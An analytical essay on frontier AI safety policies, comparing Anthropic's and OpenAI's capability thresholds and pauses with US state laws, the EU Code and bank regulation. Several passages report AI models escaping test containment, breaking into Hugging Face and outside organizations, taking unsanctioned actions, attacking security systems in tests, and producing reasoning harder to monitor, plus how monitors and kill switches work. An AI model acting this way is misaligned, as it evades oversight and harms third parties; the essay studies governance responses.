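Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring that a threshold had been crossed when it could have argued about it for months. The declaration also fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more candid when an admission does not force it to stop. Because this admission did not force Anthropic to stop, the case is weak evidence of how it would judge a threshold that did.

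### What the threshold required

The next table compares the old threshold for "dramatic acceleration" with the one that Anthropic met.

| Part | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Yearly growth in the effective computing power used for training | Pace of progress across models, or ability to replace research staff |
| Threshold | Two years of average 2018–2024 growth in one year, or roughly 1,000 times, observed or projected | Double the earlier pace, observed or expected |
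| Determination | Two executives, who must assume a crossing if they cannot rule it out | The company, with no such assumption |
| Response | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case that the model is safe | Safety projects, Risk Reports and outside review |
| Release condition | Required safeguards are in place | None, because nothing stops |
| Rule for amendment | The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the board | The board approves changes after consulting the trust, and may publish them the day they take effect |

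Both versions set the threshold at about two years of progress in one year, measured against different baselines, but the response to reaching it became much weaker. The safety projects include ambitious research on security and systematic tests of how Anthropic's models behave. The company also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. These measures are useful, but the determination added little to Anthropic's existing plans. Most of the measures were already goals in the roadmap, and the company had finished one of them, the improved search for jailbreaks, in October.

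It is unclear whether outside review is now compulsory. The minimum requirement applies to reports on "highly capable" models, and Anthropic had not found that any existing model met the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

The promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead probably does not apply either, since it would require clear evidence that no competitor, including OpenAI, was close to a similar model. Protection against government-backed theft was part of the minimum response under version 2.2 and is now one of the recommendations for the industry.

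If version 2.2 had still been in force and Anthropic had expected future models to cross its threshold too, the company would have had to specify and build ASL-4 security before training them. Karnofsky thought a similar requirement could have meant a pause of several years. Anthropic would more likely have amended the policy than paused, but in November instead of February, after a determination had been made and while a share sale was under way.

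The delay in training that Amodei announced on November 30 was a separate decision, which the policy did not require.

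## OpenAI's Astra model and the first threshold that stopped work

When Anthropic met its threshold for AI research in November 2026, its policy no longer required a pause, but OpenAI's policy still required one at its own highest thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI found that a new model called Astra might have reached the highest threshold for hacking ability. It stopped some work on Astra but let other work continue. After the first work had stopped, OpenAI was still defining the security requirements for restarting it.

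### What the policy required

OpenAI calls this threshold Critical, and its April 2025 framework gives two ways to reach it. A model with access to tools is Critical if it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" and can do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't know about, and a hardened system is one with strong defenses. A model is also Critical if it "can devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when "given only a high level desired goal".

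OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". It had specified no such standards when it published the framework. The appendix gives example safeguards only for High, the threshold below Critical. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold.

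Read literally, the rule lets OpenAI resume development once it has written a standard, even if it has not yet met that standard. Another clause partly closes this gap by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. It is also unclear whether "further development" includes a model's successors or the small experiments needed to test its safety.

Unlike Anthropic's 2025 policy, OpenAI's framework has no rule that an uncertain result counts as crossing a threshold. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will become Critical, it must add safeguards but doesn't have to halt the model's development.

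### From the July incident to Astra's release

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, in mid-July, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused work in which its frontier models could run code or use tools able to reach the internet, then restored it case by case |
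| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and promised to revise the framework |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
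| September 3 | Published a safety report on the model, now named GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra quickly. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company explained that it had tested Astra over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence behind the final determination. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both, and its browser attack could run commands on a computer that opened a malicious file.

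OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system were not "many" systems. It chose the more cautious reading, but by then it had decided that its safeguards were good enough, so the admission did not block the release. The August 7 announcement is better evidence of candor, because OpenAI made it while work was stopping.

### What stopped and what continued

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later wrote that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident. If it began soon after, most of it was over before anyone concluded that Astra might be Critical. So the incident, rather than the threshold, probably caused the pause.

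The threshold more clearly caused the August 7 pause, which applied to any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. On August 18 many of these tasks were still on hold, but some training and testing of Astra met the requirements and was going ahead. OpenAI was moving safety research to the new environments first. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and work on customer products also continued.

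The large run was meant for future versions of Astra. OpenAI held it back for longer than the two weeks, then restarted it four days before formally declaring Astra Critical.

Whether OpenAI followed its policy depends on when the policy required a halt. If it required one only after a formal determination, OpenAI didn't have to halt anything in August. OpenAI made that determination on September 1, in the same announcement that judged the safeguards sufficient, so any required halt ended as soon as it began. If the policy also required a halt for a model that might be Critical, OpenAI should have stopped all of Astra's development on August 7 until it had specified the new standard, but it did not.

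A complete halt could have done some harm, because OpenAI needed to keep testing Astra to learn how dangerous it was, so the selective pause may have been the better response. But outsiders could not have predicted the choice OpenAI made in August, because its policy called for a halt and listed no exceptions.

### Who judged the safeguards

The framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which advises them, to one-year terms. In the announcements of August 7 and September 1, OpenAI wrote that "we" had reached these conclusions. Neither announcement names a decision-maker or mentions a review by the board.

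OpenAI said the safeguards had to "robustly prevent" criminals from using Astra for serious attacks, and detect and contain harmful actions that the model took on its own. The company published some test results but no score that Astra had to reach.

In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider cannot tell whether a refusal rate of 85 percent would have delayed the release. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of getting at least one answer. The real risk should be lower, because OpenAI also uses separate filters, watches for suspicious accounts, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced hacking work.

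OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when they faced a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, unless Astra recognized that it was being tested.

InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor. OpenAI's safeguards include classifiers that check this reasoning, but they also check the model's actions.

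OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes some evidence from outside evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but the decision remained with OpenAI. Altman later promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but in November NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot program appeared much more restrictive.

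### Whether the trigger worked

Altman presented the slowdown as a promise kept. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had always planned to act "if we felt" that capabilities were advancing faster than safety. That wording fits a discretionary promise better than an automatic trigger, though the company did make real sacrifices.

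OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, as well as its largest planned training run. It described the cost of the new security as "great" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the July incident probably cost $4 million to $15 million, not including the cost of the delays. New monitoring also adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

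OpenAI accepted these burdens without waiting for its main rival. Anthropic had argued days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI also did not invoke its competitor clause in its announcements. OpenAI's decision shows that a leading developer can slow some of its work on its own for a few weeks, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that neither company was stopping.

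The less favorable reading is that OpenAI wrote the response and the release condition after the trigger fired. It had almost 16 months to specify the Critical safeguards between publishing the framework and its announcement about Astra. The framework required it to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal determination. OpenAI wrote that it had defined and begun to introduce the stronger security requirements in the weeks after the July incident, and it then decided for itself that it had met them.

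The less favorable reading seems closer to what happened, but the threshold was still useful because it gave OpenAI a specific ability to test for and a label that made the result hard to ignore. OpenAI announced its doubts within a day. It is harder to tell how much the threshold slowed the company, because Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that staff had already told a security conference that week that OpenAI was slowing its testing to improve security.

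OpenAI's plan to revise the framework adds to the uncertainty. The company said that most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted its systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That is a fair reason, since the July incident happened during internal research and much of the framework concerns releases. But a revision could also remove the requirement to halt work just after its first real test. OpenAI's November 30 proposal for industry-wide limits also left "sufficient" safeguards undefined.

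### Why the threshold missed the July incident

OpenAI had not rated any of the models involved in the July incident as Critical, and it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models as no higher than High. The Critical threshold did not produce its first warning until about three weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face.

One reason is that OpenAI set the threshold very high. A model can break into one company without being able to attack many hardened systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded during cyber tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a discussion of the framework's first draft, had expressed hope that OpenAI would lower its thresholds in the final version.

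The harm a model can do depends not only on its capability but also on what it can reach and whether it stays within its limits. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the July incident. Those safeguards were weaker during the test, and monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. According to Constantin, Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

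Testers had a good reason to weaken the safeguards, because they might otherwise underestimate the model's abilities. The framework tells them to use a version that almost never refuses and to give it the best available tools. They must therefore test the model in one of its most dangerous forms to find out whether it has crossed the threshold. A trigger based on the test result cannot prevent an accident during the test. Bank examiners don't have this problem, because calculating a capital ratio does not put depositors at risk.

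OpenAI had foreseen part of this when it described the High threshold, warning that a model able to act alone for long periods and get around isolation or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But at that threshold, OpenAI required safeguards against a misbehaving model only for "large-scale internal deployment", which does not necessarily include a test.

A developer could fix this by setting a lower threshold for containment than for stopping development. It would have to isolate and monitor any test of a High model, but would have to stop development only if a model was rated Critical. OpenAI moved in this direction in August by requiring its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools.

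### The pause of September 20 to October 1

On September 20 an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment and reached a public chatbot service. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the model had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using them with tools. The pause lasted until October 1.

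This pause covered more than the one on August 7, which had allowed work that met the new security requirements to continue. No capability threshold required the broader pause. A breach is easier to recognize than a level of ability, and nobody had to decide how many hardened systems count as "many". But a rule based on breaches takes effect only after containment has failed, so it suits accidents small enough to learn from.

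Earlier in the summer, OpenAI had also paused staff access to a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model had failed in ways that existing tests did not detect. That pause, the one after the Hugging Face incident and the one in September all followed something that had already gone wrong, and only the August 7 pause began with a capability test.

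The September escape came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large training run under new security requirements. Those requirements were supposed to ensure that no single security failure would be enough to let a model reach the internet. Whether or not the escaped model came from that run, OpenAI's research systems still had a serious gap after the company had judged its safeguards good enough to restart. This is fairly strong evidence against letting a developer judge whether it has met its own release condition, although an outside reviewer could have missed the same gap.

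During the pause, OpenAI published a proposal for firmer conditions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would make this a rule, and it described complete safety cases as a goal.

By November, frontier training ran without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. If OpenAI publishes the standard for these reviews in advance, outsiders could check its decisions against it.

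### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's August announcement also introduced a much narrower trigger. An automated system checks a model's internal activity as it produces each token and passes possible problems to more powerful monitors, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

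| Part | Critical threshold | 30-minute rule |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Tests of hacking ability and expert judgment | Continuous automated monitoring |
| Threshold | Ability to attack hardened systems without human guidance | A likely violation of a critical security boundary |
| Determination | Chief executive or a delegate, with internal advice | Staff who receive the alert; if they are unsure, they pause |
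| Response | Halt further development | Pause the activity |
| Release condition | A specified standard and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | None published |
| Rule for amendment | Chief executive or a delegate decides; review at least once a year | None published |

The rule is closer to automatic because doubt leads to a pause. It is also easier to obey because staff have to stop only one training run or test, and they don't have to declare that the company's most valuable model is too dangerous to develop. If the alert is false, the company may lose only a few hours of work.

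Even if everyone meets OpenAI's targets, the rule could still let a model keep running, and possibly do damage, for about an hour after monitors find a problem. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have another 30 minutes to investigate.

The mechanism for stopping the model also has to work. According to the headline of TechSpot's report on the September escape, OpenAI's kill switch failed. By November, OpenAI had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This speeds up the shutdown, but staff can still spend half an hour deciding whether to order it.

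A team with a deadline might also dismiss an alert too easily, or ask engineers to make the monitors less sensitive. OpenAI could make both problems easier to detect by publishing how many top-priority alerts its staff received, how many they dismissed and how many led to a pause. An outside evaluator could then check a sample of the dismissed alerts.

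## What the law makes binding

Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety policy risked little more than bad publicity. California can now fine such a developer, and New York and Illinois will soon be able to as well. But under all three laws the developer still writes the policy and may rewrite it, so a promise is binding only until the developer deletes it. European rules also limit what a developer may do if its policy is weak, though regulators there have only begun to enforce them.

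### California's duty to follow the policy

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The law requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety policy for those models.

The policy must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using its models internally. The law sets no minimum for any of them. A company could choose a very high threshold and modest safeguards and still have a lawful policy.

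The company must review its policy at least once a year and may change it at any time. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but nobody has to approve the justification.

The company must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Crossing a capability threshold doesn't count. Most types of incident must involve death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably count only under this exception, and only if OpenAI's models had used deception.

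The attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own policy, failing to report an incident or making misleading claims about its compliance. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

### The ban that New York dropped

New York's RAISE Act originally went much further. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop the deployment.

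The ban had no automatic trigger, because someone would have had to judge what was unreasonable. But a court could have made that judgment, and the company could not have avoided the ban by rewriting its policy.

The bill still contained the ban when the legislature passed it in June 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing to weaker requirements. Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeals the earlier version and replaces it with a law much like California's. It contains no ban on deployment and no power to seek an injunction.

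The penalties also shrank. The first draft set the maximum for a first violation at 5 percent of what the company had spent on computing to train its frontier models, which would have been $100 million for a company that had spent $2 billion. The version that passed in June set the maximum at $10 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* records, and the final law set it at $1 million. Later violations can cost up to $3 million each.

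When the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, it will still be somewhat stricter than California's. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects, and they must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks, will administer the law. The office can require companies to report or publish more, but the law does not direct it to set thresholds or safeguards.

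### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The annual audits and the duty to follow a published policy both begin on January 1, 2028.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

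Audits could reveal breaches that a company has not noticed or has kept quiet about. Anthropic disclosed its own late and incomplete tests in 2024, but outsiders had no way to know whether it had left anything out. However, the auditor does not have to judge whether a threshold is set at the right level, so a company with a weak policy could pass every year.

The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result, but the company can hire a different auditor the following year. An auditor may also give in to the company, as IndyMac's auditor did over its backdated capital.

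### What the European Code adds

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers may comply by following the Code of Practice or by other means. The Code's drafting chairs call it "a voluntary tool" in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

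The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), commits signatories to define "measurable" risk tiers for the main dangers, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They must outline the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far. The estimate gives a regulator a date by which to ask about missing safeguards, though it is not a deadline. The American laws have no equivalent.

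A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so, it must add safeguards and reassess the model before going ahead. It must also withhold, restrict or recall the model "as necessary".

The company still decides what counts as acceptable, but before the model goes on sale it must justify that decision in a report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, so the AI Office can check later whether any of them has occurred.

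The next table compares these rules with the law for American banks.

| Part | Three state laws | EU Code | Bank law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Company chooses | Company chooses, but tests must be "at least state-of-the-art" | Capital ratios |
| Threshold | Company chooses | Company chooses measurable tiers | Regulators set the ratios, above a minimum in the statute |
| Determination | Company | Company, though the AI Office can test the model itself | Regulator |
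| Response | Whatever the policy promises | No development, release or use while the risk is unacceptable | Mandatory restrictions, and eventually closure |
| Release condition | Whatever the policy promises | Company finds the risk acceptable, with a safety margin | Bank restores its capital |
| Rule for amendment | Company may change its policy and has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons | Company may change its policy but must log how and why; the AI Office sees the new version within five business days | Only Congress or regulators can change the rule |

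### The AI Office's powers in practice

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. In September a Commission spokesman said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

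The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office questioned the two companies about two incidents that summer: the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

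Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The answer matters for automatic triggers because a pause in training applies to a model that the company may not have offered to anyone in Europe.

Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when its powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A year earlier, the Code's drafting chairs had recommended that the safety unit grow to 100. American savings and loan regulators were also short of staff in the 1980s.

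### A policy that changes in the same week

Suppose it is March 2028 and all four sets of rules cover Larkfield, the fictional developer. Its policy promises to pause the training of any model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. On Monday its tests show that a new model can do this. Larkfield keeps training the model all week, and on Wednesday its board deletes the promise.

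Larkfield broke its policy between Monday and Wednesday, and California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for the violation. The company would have avoided the violation if it had stopped work for those two days. It has until mid-April to publish the new policy with a justification, which could simply be that its rivals had not paused.

The attorney general could argue that the old promise stayed in force until Larkfield published a replacement, because the law requires a company to comply with its published policy. Larkfield could avoid that argument by publishing the replacement on Wednesday.

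New York's law would work in much the same way, with a penalty of up to $3 million if Larkfield had broken the law before. In Illinois, the auditor should record the two days of training as a deviation in the next annual audit, possibly many months later. For the rest of the year, the auditor would presumably compare Larkfield's conduct with the new policy. None of the three laws lets an official restore the pause.

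Under the European Code, Larkfield would have to send the AI Office the unredacted new policy within five business days of confirming it and record why it made the change. It would also have to explain why a risk that called for a pause on Monday was acceptable on Wednesday. If the AI Office found the explanation unconvincing, it could test the model, demand safeguards or keep the model off the European market. But it would not have to do any of these things, and its power over training in another country is uncertain.

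The maximum fines in California and Europe are very different. Suppose Larkfield has annual revenue of $20 billion and a pause costs it $100 million a month. California's maximum penalty for one violation would equal the cost of pausing for about seven hours, while the maximum European fine, $600 million, would equal the cost of pausing for six months.

If Millbrook's leverage ratio fell to 3.4 percent, its directors could not vote two days later to lower the threshold to 3 percent. The bank would have to limit its growth and submit a recovery plan, and if its capital kept falling, it would face a deadline for closure. It could still try to avoid these requirements by hiding its losses or finding a lenient official, as IndyMac did, but Larkfield needs only a vote of its own board to escape its commitment.

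### OpenAI's two documents

A company can also limit its legal exposure by choosing which promises go into the document that the law makes binding. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which is separate from both its Preparedness Framework and the Microsoft policy of the same name. The new framework is OpenAI's official safety policy under California law and the public summary of its policy under the European Code. OpenAI said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements".

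The two documents describe the most dangerous level of hacking ability, called Critical in one and Tier 3 in the other, in almost the same words. They differ in what happens once a model reaches that level.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Official policy under California law |
| Response | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Do not deploy the model if the remaining risk is too high |
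| Models covered | No legal compute threshold | Models above the legal thresholds that OpenAI has released, and some internal uses |
| Rule for amendment | Review at least once a year | Review at least once a year; material changes and reasons public within 30 days |

The promise to halt development therefore appears only in the voluntary document. If OpenAI had ignored that promise in August, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, California would have had trouble proving that the company had broken its official policy.

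The separation is incomplete. OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, so a lawyer could argue that the official policy includes the older promise. California also bans a company from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. The policy OpenAI gives the AI Office is longer than the public summary, so it may contain a stricter rule on development.

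OpenAI has an innocent reason for keeping two documents. It can use a voluntary policy to cover models below the legal thresholds and to test new ideas before anyone knows whether they work. If the company faced a penalty for breaking any experimental promise, it might make fewer of them. But anyone who gives this explanation concedes that legal liability affects what a company is willing to promise.

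### Whether liability strengthens promises or weakens them

Supporters of these laws expect companies to take a promise more seriously when breaking it is illegal. The fines are small, but a lawsuit by an attorney general could expose internal documents and frighten customers. An employee who objects to a breach can also point to the law, and California and Illinois protect safety staff who report violations.

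The opposite worry is that the laws reward vagueness. Suppose Larkfield promises to pause at a threshold, while its rival Ashdown promises only to "consider appropriate steps". Both companies then have models that cross the threshold, and neither pauses. The states can fine Larkfield but probably not Ashdown, although both did the same thing.

The best evidence for the worry is that OpenAI left its promise to halt development out of its official policy. The timing of two other changes adds slight support. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and Meta softened the wording of some of its responses in April. But neither company cited liability as a reason, and developers had been loosening their policies since at least 2024, before the law existed. A maximum penalty of $1 million also seems too small to explain a change that Anthropic spent a year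 preparing.

Some companies still made strong promises after the law took effect. Microsoft promised a pause, and xAI promised limits on development, release and use. But each company judges for itself whether a risk is serious enough for its promise to apply, so an attorney general would struggle to prove a breach. Companies may have found that they can safely promise a severe response if they keep the threshold vague.

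The evidence that liability makes companies more open is stronger. Microsoft and OpenAI both now promise to publish major changes within 30 days, the same deadline as in SB 53. Anthropic's disclosure in its November prospectus is further evidence, though the pressure to disclose probably came from securities law, under which investors can claim far more than $1 million.

So far, the law seems to have exposed policy changes more than it has prevented them, and it has probably given companies a reason to keep their most exact promises out of the binding text. Lawmakers could remove that reason by requiring every large developer to meet the same minimum. A bill in the New York State Senate would direct the new office to set minimum standards for safety policies by July 2028. Lawmakers could also place the 30-day period before a change takes effect instead of after it. Larkfield's promise would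 then have stayed in force until the middle of April despite Wednesday's vote, and the public would have had a month to object.
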